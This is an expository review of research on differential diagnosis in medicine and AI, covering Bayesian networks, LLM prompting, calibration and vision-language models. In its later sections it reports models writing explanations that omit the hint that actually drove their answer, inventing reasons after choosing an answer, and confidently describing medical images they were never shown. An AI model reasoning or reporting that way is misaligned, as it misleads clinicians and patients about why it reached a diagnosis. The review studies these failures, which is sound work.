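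Doctors skipped Isabel for only 40 patients, so non-use does not explain the result. Hautz and colleagues point out that in written cases, faulty reasoning is the only error a doctor can make. In an emergency department, doctors also fail to collect information, and they work with constant interruptions. Senior doctors also discussed every patient, which may have left less for the software to correct. The lists seem to have barely changed what doctors wrote down, since 79% of patients in the Isabel periods left the department with no alternative diagnosis on record, compared with 78% of the others. The trial could have missed a small benefit, but it does not support routine use.

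### Radiology's lists and networks

Radiologists have long used lists of causes for each finding, called gamuts. For example, MAGIC DR is a short gamut for ring-enhancing brain lesions. INTERNIST-1 compiled similar lists automatically by searching its disease profiles for each finding. A radiologist with two findings can keep only the diseases on both lists, but this ignores how often each disease produces each finding. Abscess and metastasis would both be on the lists for ring enhancement and restricted diffusion, although restricted diffusion is several times as common in abscess.

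A Bayesian network can include those frequencies. *Artificial Intelligence System Approaching Neuroradiologist-level Differential Diagnosis Accuracy at Brain MRI* (Rauschecker, Rudie and colleagues, 2020) describes one for 19 brain diseases. A neural network marks abnormal areas on the scan. Image-processing software then measures 18 features, such as the size and location of the lesions, so nobody has to type in a description. The Bayesian network combines these features with the patient's age, sex, immune status, any recent viral illness and the duration of symptoms. The researchers took the probability of each feature in each disease from published statistics or expert judgment, then adjusted it using 86 training cases.

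To compare two diseases, the network in effect multiplies their prior odds by one factor for each finding. This factor is the chance of the finding in the first disease divided by its chance in the second. It shows how much the finding contributed, so a person can trace why the network dismissed a disease. Suppose the network is comparing active multiple sclerosis with progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a viral brain infection that mostly affects people with weakened immune systems. The prior odds are 1 to 1, and the figures are illustrative.

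| Observation | Chance in PML | Chance in multiple sclerosis | Effect on the odds of PML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal immune status | 0.05 | 0.90 | ÷ 18 |
| Lesion in the bridge between the halves of the brain | 0.25 | 0.75 | ÷ 3 |
| No contrast enhancement | 0.80 | 0.40 | × 2 |

The odds of PML fall to 1 to 27, a probability of about 4%. The table shows that this low probability depends almost entirely on the patient's immune status. If a doctor then discovers that the patient takes a drug that suppresses the immune system, the first factor might change from ÷ 18 to × 9.5, and the probability of PML would rise to 86%. A reader told only that "PML is unlikely" would not know how much that conclusion depended on immune status.

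Rauschecker and colleagues tested the system on 92 patients. It included the right disease among its first three choices in 91% of cases, compared with 86% for academic neuroradiologists, 77% for radiologists training in the specialty and 57% for general radiologists. It ranked the right disease first in only 55%. Radiologists did much worse on rare diseases than on common ones (47% against 78% for their first three choices), while the system's accuracy was similar for both.

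The system also gave its first choice a higher probability when that choice was right (63% on average) than when it was wrong (47%). The average across all 92 cases works out to about 56%, almost the same as its accuracy, but this does not prove that the system was well calibrated at every level of confidence. The test also included nearly equal numbers of each disease, so a hospital would have to supply its own prior probabilities before trusting the percentages.

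The researchers also removed groups of features to see how much each contributed.

| Features removed | Right disease first | Right disease in first three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 91% |
| Five clinical features | 37% | 68% |
| Signal, such as diffusion and enhancement | 52% | 86% |
| Location | 47% | 84% |
| Size and number of lesions | 57% | 82% |
| All imaging features | 26% | 54% |

Removing five simple facts about the patient worsened the generator's results more than removing any one group of imaging features. This is the clearest measurement of how much a generator's output depends on its input.

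The network's calculation can be traced but still be wrong. Like INTERNIST-1, the network can count related features twice, such as a lesion's volume and its pressure on the surrounding brain. If the first step marks the wrong area of the scan, every later factor may be wrong too. If the scan showed an abscess, which is not among the network's 19 diseases, it would divide the full 100% probability among diseases the patient did not have.

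## Does a language model diagnose better when it must produce a differential?

Rauschecker and colleagues' network covered only the 19 diseases its builders had entered, but a language model can write a differential for almost any case. The easiest way to get one is to ask for it in the prompt. Researchers have mostly tested this on written cases, scoring only whether the diagnosis was right. Asking for a differential made one weak model less accurate and had little effect on a stronger model's accuracy. Researchers have barely studied its effect on unsupported conclusions.

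### Five prompts for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

The best-known comparison is now mainly of historical interest because it used two OpenAI models that are several generations old. In *Diagnostic reasoning prompts reveal the potential for large language model interpretability* (2024), Savage, Nayak and colleagues took diagnostic questions from the US medical licensing exam and removed the answer options, so the models had to name a disease themselves. Two physicians graded each answer without knowing which prompt had produced it.

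One prompt asked for an ordinary chain of thought. Another told the model to create a differential step by step, then determine the right answer. The other three asked it to reason from associations between signs and diseases ("intuitive"), from the body's mechanisms ("analytic"), or by updating probabilities ("Bayesian"). Every prompt included two worked examples.

| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
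| Ordinary chain of thought | 46% | 76% |
| Differential diagnosis | 38% | 78% |
| Intuitive | 48% | 77% |
| Analytic | 40% | 78% |
| Bayesian | 42% | 72% |

The differential prompt lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy by 8.9 percentage points (confidence interval 3.4 to 14), a drop too large to attribute to chance. It raised GPT-4's accuracy by 2.2 points, but the interval runs from a loss of 2.3 to a gain of 6.7. Savage and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on about 300 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, where it scored 34% with the differential prompt and 38% with the ordinary one. The interval for that difference also included zero.

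GPT-3.5 did benefit from reasoning in general. It scored only 31% without worked examples or step-by-step reasoning. While developing the prompts, the researchers noticed that it did better when they asked for step-by-step reasoning without prescribing the steps. A prescribed procedure may have been too difficult for a weak model, much as guided reflection did not help Lambe and colleagues' medical students.

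Savage and colleagues suggest three reasons why GPT-4 did not benefit. Its way of reaching a diagnosis may differ so much from a doctor's that a doctor's methods do not help it. It may reach an answer first and then write it up in the form the prompt requires. Or the case descriptions may contain no further information for it to use. The last reason fits the exam questions better than the journal cases, where GPT-4 got most of the diagnoses wrong.

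### Six causes and one sign

The worked examples suggest a simpler reason. In one, an 80-year-old woman becomes breathless, feverish and confused shortly after hip surgery, and has petechiae (pinpoint spots of bleeding in the skin) on her chest. The model answer for the differential prompt lists six possible causes: pulmonary embolism, fat embolism, heart attack, blood loss, anaphylaxis and a drug reaction. It then gives fat embolism as the diagnosis, on the grounds that petechiae make it more likely.

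That answer gives no evidence against the other five causes, although the case contains some. Her blood pressure was 155/95, which counts against severe blood loss and anaphylaxis, and her heart tracing showed only a fast rhythm, which counts somewhat against a heart attack. An ordinary blood clot in the lung would be harder to dismiss, so it most needed discussion. The example teaches the model to write a list and then infer the diagnosis from a single finding.

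The other worked example has the same weakness. A 55-year-old man has chest pain two months after a heart attack, and the model answer again lists six possible causes before giving the diagnosis as Dressler syndrome, an inflammation around the heart that can follow a heart attack. The answer omits his normal level of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, even though this result is good evidence against a second heart attack.

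The Bayesian examples were worse still. For the woman with petechiae, the example answer starts with a 0.05% probability of fat embolism and raises it to 5% for the petechiae, then 10% for the confusion and 60% for the surgery. The first step multiplies the odds by about 105 without reference to how often petechiae occur in other diseases. For the man with chest pain, the final calculation gives a 55% probability of a heart attack, but the next sentence gives the diagnosis as Dressler syndrome. GPT-4's poor score with this prompt is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would do with a sound Bayesian method.

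So the study compared ordinary reasoning with a simple list of possibilities, not with a tested list.

Savage and colleagues' results on GPT-4's written reasoning are more relevant to overconfidence. They examined 100 explanations and found false logic in 65% of those that led to a wrong answer and 18% of those that led to a right one. If 78% of answers are right, as with the differential prompt, an answer with false logic would be wrong about half the time, and one without it about 11% of the time. A doctor who spots a logical error therefore has good reason to distrust the diagnosis, but finding no error is much weaker evidence that the diagnosis is right.

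### More structure and more checking

In a later test on radiology cases, a model diagnosed slightly better when it first organized the case information, a step that did not involve listing alternatives. *Structured clinical reasoning prompt enhances LLM's diagnostic capabilities* (2024) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, on the text of 322 "Diagnosis Please" quizzes from the journal *Radiology*. With an ordinary chain of thought, its first diagnosis was right in 56.5% of cases. When it first sorted the information into patient history and imaging findings, the figure rose to 60.6%. The right disease was among its first three diagnoses in 70.5% of cases, up from 66.5%.

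Both improvements amount to about 13 more cases out of 322. The experiment tested whether careful preparation improves a differential. Because the model gave three diagnoses under every condition, the results can't show whether producing a differential improves a diagnosis. They are still useful because the sorting step makes the model set out the findings before it interprets them. But someone had already written those findings down, and a model that works from the image could misread it and then sort the mistaken findings.

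Zhou, Lin and colleagues, in *Explainable differential diagnosis with dual-inference large language models* (2025), came much closer to a tested list. Their system, Dual-Inf, divides the work among several language models:

1. The first model lists diagnoses that could explain the patient's symptoms.
2. Another recalls the typical signs of each disease on that list.
3. Another compares those signs with the patient's notes and removes diagnoses that have little support.
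4. The first model reconsiders the removed diagnoses, and the process repeats for up to five rounds.

Zhou and colleagues tested Dual-Inf on 560 written cases for which physicians had listed the reasonable diagnoses (4.6 per case on average) and the evidence for each. Using GPT-4, Dual-Inf scored 0.533 for accuracy against the physicians' lists, compared with 0.472 for the best ordinary method, which combined several chains of thought. Its explanations improved more, from 0.334 to 0.446 on a measure of agreement with the physicians' evidence. They report that the full system also did better than versions with parts removed, including one without the second step. This is the best evidence so far that checking expected signs helps more than listing diseases alone.

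The score measures agreement with an expert's list, and Dual-Inf does not have to choose a final diagnosis or state its confidence, so the result is not evidence that the system draws fewer unsupported conclusions. The count of factual errors is hard to interpret. One sentence in the paper appears to give 17 for Dual-Inf and 8.2 for the comparison method, yet Zhou and colleagues conclude in the discussion that Dual-Inf reduced every type of error. They also acknowledge that the second step depends on the model's own medical knowledge, so a model with incorrect information about how a disease looks will dismiss it for the wrong reason.

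A newer model might compare alternatives without a special prompt if it has more time to reason. In *Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes*, Diyasena, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) compared the fast "Instant" mode of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with its slower "Thinking" mode. They tested each mode three times on 193 multiple-choice questions from a British exam for physicians. Instant answered 94.8% correctly and Thinking 97.2%.

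Thinking made 16 errors and Instant made 30. But when Diyasena and colleagues counted a question as correct if the model got it right at least twice, the modes differed on only seven questions. Thinking did better on six of them, which could be chance (P = .125). A larger share of Thinking's errors involved flawed logic, whereas Instant more often misread the question or chose a familiar answer. Exam questions list the possible answers and need no image, and the models had little room to improve on this exam. As with GPT-5 on the RadLE cases, the model could reason longer without producing a differential.

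### Good diagnoses and poor differentials

*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) reports the 29-vignette study that Managed Healthcare Executive described. The researchers tested 21 models, from older ones like Claude 3 Opus to GPT-5, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus, on teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference. As each case unfolds, the model first chooses the diseases that belong in the differential, then selects tests, makes a final diagnosis and plans treatment.

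Many models failed more than 80% of the differential questions. TechTarget's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning, study finds* reports that these models got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time when given complete information. Rao and colleagues conclude that language models "collapse prematurely onto single answers", whereas doctors keep several possibilities open.

The scoring makes this contrast look larger than it is. A differential question had several correct options, and the model failed it unless it chose all of them and no others. A model that judged each of eight options correctly 82% of the time, independently of the rest, would get all eight right only about 20% of the time (0.82⁸) and so fail about 80% of such questions. Using a statistical model of accuracy on individual questions, Rao and colleagues estimated the gap between final diagnosis and differential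 at about 21 percentage points, which is substantial but much smaller than the gap between failing 10% of questions and failing 80%.

The failure rate also cannot show that the models stopped considering alternatives too early, because adding one unlikely disease, which keeps too many possibilities open, counts as the same failure as omitting a likely one. The models also had less information for the differential questions, which came before the test results. The researchers left optional reasoning settings off. Models built for reasoning did better overall, though differentials were a weak point for them too.

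Other evaluations have found the opposite. In *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, a study of hospital records for patients with acute poisoning, DeepSeek received an almost perfect average score of 4.98 for its differentials, including the evidence for telling the diseases apart, but physicians were better at identifying the current diagnosis. GPT-5.1 often listed the correct disease among the alternatives instead of first.

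A model can write a good list and still leave much of the diagnostic work undone. In an older paper, *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports*, GPT-4 included the right diagnosis among its ten suggestions in 340 of 392 cases but ranked it first in only 214, so in 126 cases it listed the right diagnosis below a wrong one. Across GPT-4 and two weaker models, the lists contained 823 correct entries and 10,875 incorrect ones. Most of that imbalance is unavoidable because a list of ten usually has at most one right answer, but someone still has to eliminate about nine suggestions per patient.

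The studies disagree partly because they used different scoring criteria. Rao and colleagues required an exact match with a textbook's list, while the poisoning study gave credit for full coverage and explanation. Neither tested whether a model that wrote a better differential then made a more accurate or more cautious diagnosis.

### Asking for a differential from an image

Asking a model for a differential diagnosis of an image can produce more false statements. In *HalluCXR*, Wang and Li (2026) gave six models 856 chest X-rays and three kinds of prompt. The prompts asked for a description of all visible findings, a differential diagnosis, or a yes-or-no answer about a single finding. The researchers used software to compare each answer with labels taken from the radiologist's report. They counted a hallucination when the model reported a finding missing from the labels or left out one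 that the labels included.

The table shows the share of answers with at least one hallucination for the five models that write free text.

| Model | Description | Differential | Yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96% | 97% | 21% |
| GPT-5.1 | 87% | 97% | 30% |
| InternVL2 | 97% | 99% | 34% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 82% | 99% | 21% |
| Qwen2-VL | 83% | 99% | 65% |

These numbers probably overstate the harm. The software searched for keywords, and its labels included diseases such as pneumonia. It recognized phrases like "ruled out", but it seems likely to have counted "possible pneumonia" as an invented finding, even though a differential is supposed to list possibilities. A model could also answer the question properly without repeating every finding, and the software would count the missing ones as omissions.

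Part of the increase may still be real. The prompt asked for a differential even when the X-ray was normal, which implied that there was something to explain. Wang and Li suggest that this could encourage speculation. An AI system that is always asked to list alternatives should therefore also be allowed to report no abnormality.

Error rates on the yes-or-no questions make the models look more reliable than they were, because the correct answer was "yes" 79% of the time. A model that always said yes would be wrong on only 21% of questions, and LLaVA-NeXT did roughly that. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on findings that were present and findings that were absent, was 50%, no better than guessing. GPT-5.1's balanced accuracy was 74%.

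Changing the prompt also may not help a model see a finding it has missed. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested several models on 432 X-rays with a confirmed pneumothorax, air between the lung and the chest wall that can make the lung collapse. HuatuoGPT, Qwen and MedVLM-R1 detected none of them, not even the 144 largest. Another model, Lingshu, detected 86%, so the information was in the images. Qwen still detected none under any of four prompts. The prompts did not ask for a differential, but a model that answers "no" to a direct question about a pneumothorax would have little basis for including one in a differential.

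### Prompts and overconfidence

The most thorough test of prompts and calibration in medical vision-language models found that no prompt reliably corrected overconfidence. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models from three families, with 2 billion to 38 billion parameters, on 2,012 questions about medical images. Many asked for something simpler than a diagnosis, such as which organ or type of scan an image showed.

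The researchers first measured confidence by asking the model each question 20 times and counting how often it gave its most common answer. The table shows the smallest and largest model in each family.

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, 2 billion | 56% | 86% |
| Qwen3-VL, 32 billion | 65% | 95% |
| InternVL3, 2 billion | 55% | 77% |
| InternVL3, 38 billion | 55% | 77% |
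| LLaVA-NeXT, 7 billion | 43% | 64% |
| LLaVA-NeXT, 34 billion | 47% | 75% |

All the models were overconfident, and greater size did not reduce their overconfidence. The larger Qwen model was more accurate than the smaller one, but its confidence was higher by the same amount.

Byun and colleagues then asked the models to state their confidence in several ways. They tried a plain percentage, a percentage after a chain of thought, a verbal description such as "highly likely", a separate follow-up question about the answer, and a warning that the model would be punished for confident mistakes. They also tried a prompt they call Top-K, which asked for the three best guesses with a probability for each. Top-K is the closest of these to a ranked differential, and only it consistently improved calibration.

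To measure calibration, the researchers sorted answers into groups by stated confidence and calculated the expected calibration error:

ECE = the sum over all groups of (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

A model that gave every answer 90% confidence and was right half the time would have an error of 0.40. On open-ended questions, models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had an average error of 0.419 with the plain request and 0.356 with Top-K. Naming alternatives reduced the error, but the models remained badly overconfident.

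The improvement may have little to do with weighing evidence. The three probabilities had to add up to 100%, so any probability given to the second and third guesses reduced what was left for the first. Tversky and Koehler found that people, too, can become less confident in the leading possibility when others are named, even without new evidence against it. The prompt also left no probability for answers outside the three guesses, which inflates the percentages whenever the right answer is missing.

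A correction after the model has answered worked much better. Platt scaling takes cases with known answers and fits a curve that converts the model's confidence c into a more realistic probability:

corrected confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a × c + d))

The numbers a and d come from the known cases. If a model's answers at 95% confidence have been right only 55% of the time, the fitted curve should turn 95% into something near 55%. The adjustment reduced the average error from 0.419 to 0.042 on open-ended questions and from 0.243 to 0.038 on yes-or-no questions.

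However, Platt scaling cannot separate right answers from wrong ones when the model has given both the same confidence. It also keeps answers in the same order of confidence, so a wrong diagnosis at 95% still ranks above a right one at 90%. That matters if a hospital wants to send only the least certain cases to a radiologist.

To rank answers by confidence more accurately, Byun and colleagues added a measure of how closely an answer depends on the image. They had the model answer ten times with the original image and ten times with a slightly altered copy, then estimated the risk of hallucination from the pattern of answers. The chance that a right answer received higher confidence than a wrong one rose by 5.3 percentage points on average, and by 7.3 points on open-ended questions. Most of the benefit required only 10 to 25 cases with known answers. This method checks the model's use of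 the image more directly than a written list of alternatives does.

Michael, BenShushan and Bien (2026) found in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that models answering general questions are most overconfident on difficult tests and underconfident on easy ones. If the same pattern holds in radiology, a confidence correction fitted to routine scans could leave a model overconfident on hard ones, where a differential is most useful.

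Giving a model alternative answers can improve its calibration. *Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) found that larger models became much better calibrated when they saw incorrect answer options alongside the question, while smaller models still struggled. But the correct answer is normally among such options, whereas a model that writes its own differential may leave it out, as Shi and Tong's bone tumor cases showed.

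A model may also be too lenient when it checks its own list. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when it appeared to come from a user. For some wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when the answer appeared to be the user's and as high as 60% when it appeared to be the model's. Presenting a differential as someone else's work before the model checks it might therefore help, although Byun and colleagues' follow-up question, which similarly called the model's answer a "proposed answer", did not reliably improve calibration.

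### Training on radiologists' reasoning

Developers can also train a model on reasoning that contains a differential, rather than request one in the prompt. Myronenko, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis*, asked radiologists to think aloud as they read chest X-rays, including their doubts and the alternatives they considered. This produced 100 detailed examples. They then had a language model rewrite about 100,000 ordinary reports in the same style, instructing it to blend differential diagnoses into the observations.

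The rewriting model worked from the report's text, not the X-ray. One original report described a small pneumothorax, a chest tube, and fluid around the lung with a nearby opacity that could be partial lung collapse. The rewritten version attributes the fluid to the pneumothorax "or an underlying infection". Infection is a reasonable possibility, but it was not in the radiologist's report, and the model added it without checking the image. Training on such text teaches a model how to phrase a differential but may not teach it how to test one.

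The next stage of training did not reward sound comparison either. The model wrote its reasoning and then a list of abnormalities, and the main part of its reward was

number of abnormalities on both the model's list and the correct list ÷ number on either list

The model would score 1/3 if it reported fluid and a pneumothorax when the correct list was fluid and an enlarged heart. Two answers with the same list earned the same reward even if one compared the alternatives carefully and the other invented its reasons. A penalty for very short answers also encouraged the model to write more, whether or not the extra text had support.

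The method improved detection on a test set from another hospital. The average F1 score, which balances missed findings against false alarms, rose from 33% for the original model to 50% after training on the rewritten reports and to 60% after the reward stage. Training on only a quarter of the rewritten reports still gave a final score of 59.7%, so the amount of differential-style text made little difference.

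None of these comparisons isolates the effect of listing alternative diagnoses. Myronenko and colleagues varied the amount of training data and the stages of training, but they did not train a second model on the same reports with the differentials removed. Two radiologists who used the system on ten cases mostly agreed that its reasoning contained no speculative or unsupported statements (an average rating of 4.7 out of 5). They did not rate a version without differentials, and ten cases are too few to estimate how often such statements occur.

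The trained model could still infer a diagnosis from a single finding. In one case it reported a pneumothorax and, when asked for evidence, cited a chest drain. Doctors often insert a drain to treat a pneumothorax, so the two appear together in training data, but a drain can also remove fluid or stay in place after the lung re-expands. Myronenko and colleagues point out that the explanation at least let a reader find the mistake.

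*Teaching AI Stepwise Diagnostic Reasoning with Report-Guided Chain-of-Thought Learning* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a chest X-ray model called DiagCoT that was trained in a similar way. Before writing a report, the model reasons through the lungs, heart, bones and other regions, which is closer to a systematic search than to a differential. When the researchers left out the entire reasoning stage of training, the model's reports were less similar in wording to those of radiologists. But this removed everything the stage taught, not just any alternative diagnoses it contained.

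### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have tested whether requiring a model to exclude alternatives makes its unsupported conclusions less common, although several come close in one respect.

Two psychiatric benchmarks directly grade how well a model rules out other diagnoses. *MentalHospital* (2026) caps an answer at 3 out of 5 if its differential is only a list or a one-sentence exclusion, however long or well organized the answer is. Under that rule, the fat embolism example that Savage and colleagues gave their models could not have scored above 3. *MentalSeek-Dx* (2026) has graders check whether the model justified its exclusions with clinical evidence. Such rubrics could measure whether a diagnosis is supported, but grading answers with them does not show how prompts that require exclusion change those answers compared with prompts that don't.

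Other researchers have changed the instructions without measuring this outcome. *Evaluation and mitigation of cognitive biases in medical language models* describes a prompt that instructs a model to look for information both for and against its first hypothesis. The prompt resembles the advice that helped people in Koriat and colleagues' experiments, but the model does not have to name another disease or rule one out.

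Maximin Lange and colleagues developed a framework called BODHI, which has a model present its differential and ask the doctor for the information needed to narrow it. According to Managed Healthcare Executive, BODHI raised one model's rate of asking an appropriate clarifying question from less than 8% to 97%, and another's from zero to about 74%. However, the researchers have tested it only on written cases, and a higher rate of questions does not show that the eventual diagnoses were better supported.

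*EuroRadQA* already contains the materials for a direct test in radiology, including an expert-written caption for each image and an expert discussion of each case. Researchers could run the same model on these cases with a prompt for one diagnosis, a prompt for a ranked list, and a prompt that requires evidence against each alternative, allowing equal reasoning time for each. They could then use the expert discussions to check whether the evidence supports each exclusion. Repeating the test with captions in place of the images would show how many of the unsupported conclusions began with a misread scan.

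## Does a written exclusion show that the model examined the evidence?

Suppose a model writes "there is no sign of collapse, so pneumonia is more likely". This sentence reflects how the model examined the X-ray only if the model got the finding from the image and the diagnosis depends on that finding. A language model can write the same sentence when neither is true. It can also settle on a diagnosis first and then produce reasons for rejecting the alternatives.

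*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) showed that such text can be convincing even when the model has seen no image. The researchers asked GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and other models about images without attaching them. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. When Gemini 3 Pro was repeatedly asked to diagnose missing medical images, it named diseases much more often than it reported a normal result. The researchers saw no noticeable difference between these descriptions and those the models wrote about real images.

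Four of the models kept 70 to 80% of their usual accuracy on six benchmarks without the images, so a reader cannot tell from the text alone whether a model used the image. Many benchmark questions reveal the answer in their wording, so this result does not prove that the models ignore images they do receive.

### Does the answer depend on the written reasons?

*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) reports that research since 2023 on language models in general has shown that an explanation can omit whatever changed the answer. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi et al., 2026) tested this with GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 text-only medical exam questions. When the researchers added a hint that named a wrong answer, the models chose that answer 74 to 85% of the time. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about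 half of these cases, and the other two models' explanations almost never did. A doctor would have read medical reasons for a diagnosis that the model had usually chosen because of the hint.

In another experiment, each model gave up to five reasons for its answer and matched each to a quotation from the question. The researchers then blacked out one quotation at a time and asked again. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer. The researchers interpret this as a sign that models often write reasons to fit an answer they already have.

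That result is weaker than it looks. One question described a baby with repeated infections, light skin, silver hair and large vacuoles in his white blood cells, which together suggest Chediak-Higashi syndrome. A doctor who had relied on the silver hair could still make the diagnosis without it. Afolabi and colleagues also report that removing a finding helped more often than it hurt, but they compare the share of wrong answers corrected with the share of right answers made wrong, and each model had only 8 to 14 wrong answers. Average accuracy fell slightly, so the removals must have changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

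An explanation that omits a hint may still have influenced the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) reports that up to 72% of explanations that failed the hint test passed another test of faithfulness. With a different kind of hint, however, almost none passed.

Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, tested the influence of written reasoning more directly. They changed one clinical detail in a model's own reasoning about a radiology image, such as whether a finding was present, and checked whether the answer changed to match. They gave yes-or-no questions to two small medical models, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma. When the edited text replaced the model's own reasoning, LLaVA-Med's answer followed it 74% of the time and MedGemma's 62%. Rewording the reasoning without changing any clinical fact changed at most about 3% of answers.

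When the prompt presented the same edited text as outside evidence, LLaVA-Med followed it only 33% of the time, so an experimenter could have reached opposite conclusions about the same model depending on the method. The kind of detail also mattered, since even with the stronger method, the answer followed a switch between left and right only 17% of the time in LLaVA-Med and 47% in MedGemma.

These models' reasoning affected their answers, but it may not have come from the image. The models often followed edited text even though the image had not changed. When the researchers presented the text as outside evidence and replaced the image with a gray rectangle, the edits changed answers even more often, by 2 percentage points in LLaVA-Med and 12 in MedGemma. A model that follows its own written findings this closely will also follow findings it has invented, such as the cysts that GPT-5 reported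 in normal kidneys.

A model can also learn to write reasons because its training requires them. Wei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves LLM Accuracy and Reasoning in Disease Classification*, trained a Llama model to list the diseases in written radiology reports. Training on correct lists raised its F1 score on 1,000 reports from 45% to 81%, but the model stopped giving reasons. A second stage rewarded correct lists and a required format that included reasons. The reasons partly returned, and the score was 80%. Two other models improved in the second stage, so reasons are sometimes relevant to accuracy. *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts* (2026), however, found that models were often less accurate on medical images when they wrote a chain of thought than when they answered directly.

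### Does the diagnosis depend on the image?

In *DrVD-Bench*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on questions that follow a doctor's steps, from the type of scan to the organ, the lesion and the diagnosis. Twelve models scored higher on diagnosis than on questions about lesions, although guessing would score about 25% on both. OpenAI's o3 scored 48% on diagnosis and 41% on lesions. The researchers call this "overdiagnosis without understanding".

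Another test measured whether the models recognized that a lesion was missing after it had been digitally removed from an image. On CT scans, o3 scored 19% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 16%, both worse than guessing. The same models scored 52% and 71% on CT diagnosis.

The gap between diagnosis and lesion scores is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two sets of questions were about different images. In another part of DrVD-Bench, five models answered questions about both the lesion and the diagnosis for the same image, and all five did better on the lesion. It would be more useful to know how often a model got the diagnosis right but the lesion wrong on the same image.

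That part of the benchmark also gives a reason for caution about step-by-step exclusions. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 55% of diagnoses right when it received all the questions about an image together, but only 35% when it answered them one at a time, with each answer added to the next prompt. Early mistakes probably carried over into later answers.

Swapping the image shows more directly whether an answer depends on it. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, tested eight systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. They kept each question the same and replaced the X-ray with another patient's. In one swap the new X-ray had the opposite answer, so a model that had correctly reported a finding now received an X-ray without it. In the other swap the new X-ray had the same answer. The researchers then calculated

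dependence on the finding = share of correct answers changed by the opposite-answer swap − share changed by the same-answer swap

A perfect reader would score 100 percentage points. A model that always gives the same answer would score 0, and so would a model whose answers change equally often under both swaps.

They also placed a black rectangle over the region a radiologist had marked as showing the finding, and then over an equal area elsewhere, usually the mirror position on the other side of the chest. The table gives the share of correct answers that changed in each test. It leaves out two systems that received only the question text.

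| System | Opposite-answer swap | Same-answer swap | Marked region covered | Equal area elsewhere covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 54% | 22% | 30% | 10% |
| Qwen3-VL | 48% | 26% | 18% | 14% |
| MedGemma 1.5 | 54% | 24% | 34% | 15% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 15% | 14% | Too few answers | Too few answers |
| LLaVA-Med | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Image-only classifier | 60% | 18% | 6% | 3% |

Gemma, Qwen and MedGemma used the images, but they kept about half of their correct answers when the X-ray no longer supported them. LLaVA-Med answered yes to every question. In Bhowal and colleagues' experiment, a LLaVA-Med model of the same size followed its written reasoning more closely than MedGemma did. The two experiments used different questions, but together they suggest that a model's answer can depend heavily on its reasoning while the image has little effect on the answer or the reasoning.

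Neither high accuracy nor high confidence guaranteed that a system had used the image. A text-only version of MedGemma scored 55% overall, more than LLaVA-Med or Mistral. It scored 92% on a group of questions in which every finding was present, because it nearly always answered yes. Qwen was more confident on average in correct answers that stayed the same when the marked region was covered (94%) than in those that changed (82%).

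Text from the patient's record can also outweigh the image. Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, gave models chest X-rays with accompanying text and asked whether each X-ray was normal or abnormal. They then replaced either the text or the image with that of a patient with the opposite diagnosis.

| What the model received | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
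|---|---|---|
| Matching image and text | 83% | 83% |
| Original image, opposite text | 18% | 17% |
| Opposite image, original text | 82% | 82% |
| Text only | 83% | 83% |
| Image only | 67% | 68% |

A model that relied entirely on the text and was right 83% of the time should be right about 17% of the time with the opposite text. Both models came very close to that, so the image hardly affected their answers when text was available.

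However, Restrepo and colleagues describe the text both as a radiology report and as a clinical history. If it was a report stating the finding, relying on it was fairly sensible, and the results exaggerate the effect of an ordinary history. The models were also better at ignoring irrelevant text than contradictory text. Adding five unrelated reports, such as one on a knee X-ray, lowered GPT-5's accuracy only from 86% to 84%, though it lowered the accuracy of an older model, LLaVA 1.5, from 79% to 66%. A hospital that gives a model earlier reports should therefore check whether a phrase like "no fluid around the lung" came from today's image or from the record.

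### What a checkable exclusion contains

Some benchmarks grade how well models use absent findings. *MedConsultBench* (2026) assesses whether a model uses them to exclude diagnoses in conversations with patients. *MedCEG* (2025) gives its top score to answers that explain how absent findings help rule out other diseases. Its sample answer treats the absence of leg swelling and pain on breathing as strong evidence against a blood clot in the lung. But the answer omits how often such a clot causes either symptom, so a reader cannot judge whether their absence would lower a 20% probability of a clot to 15% or to 2%.

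A checkable exclusion has five parts: the alternative disease, the finding expected if the patient had it, where the model looked for that finding, the result, and how much the result changes the probability. The result should be "present", "absent" or "not assessable".

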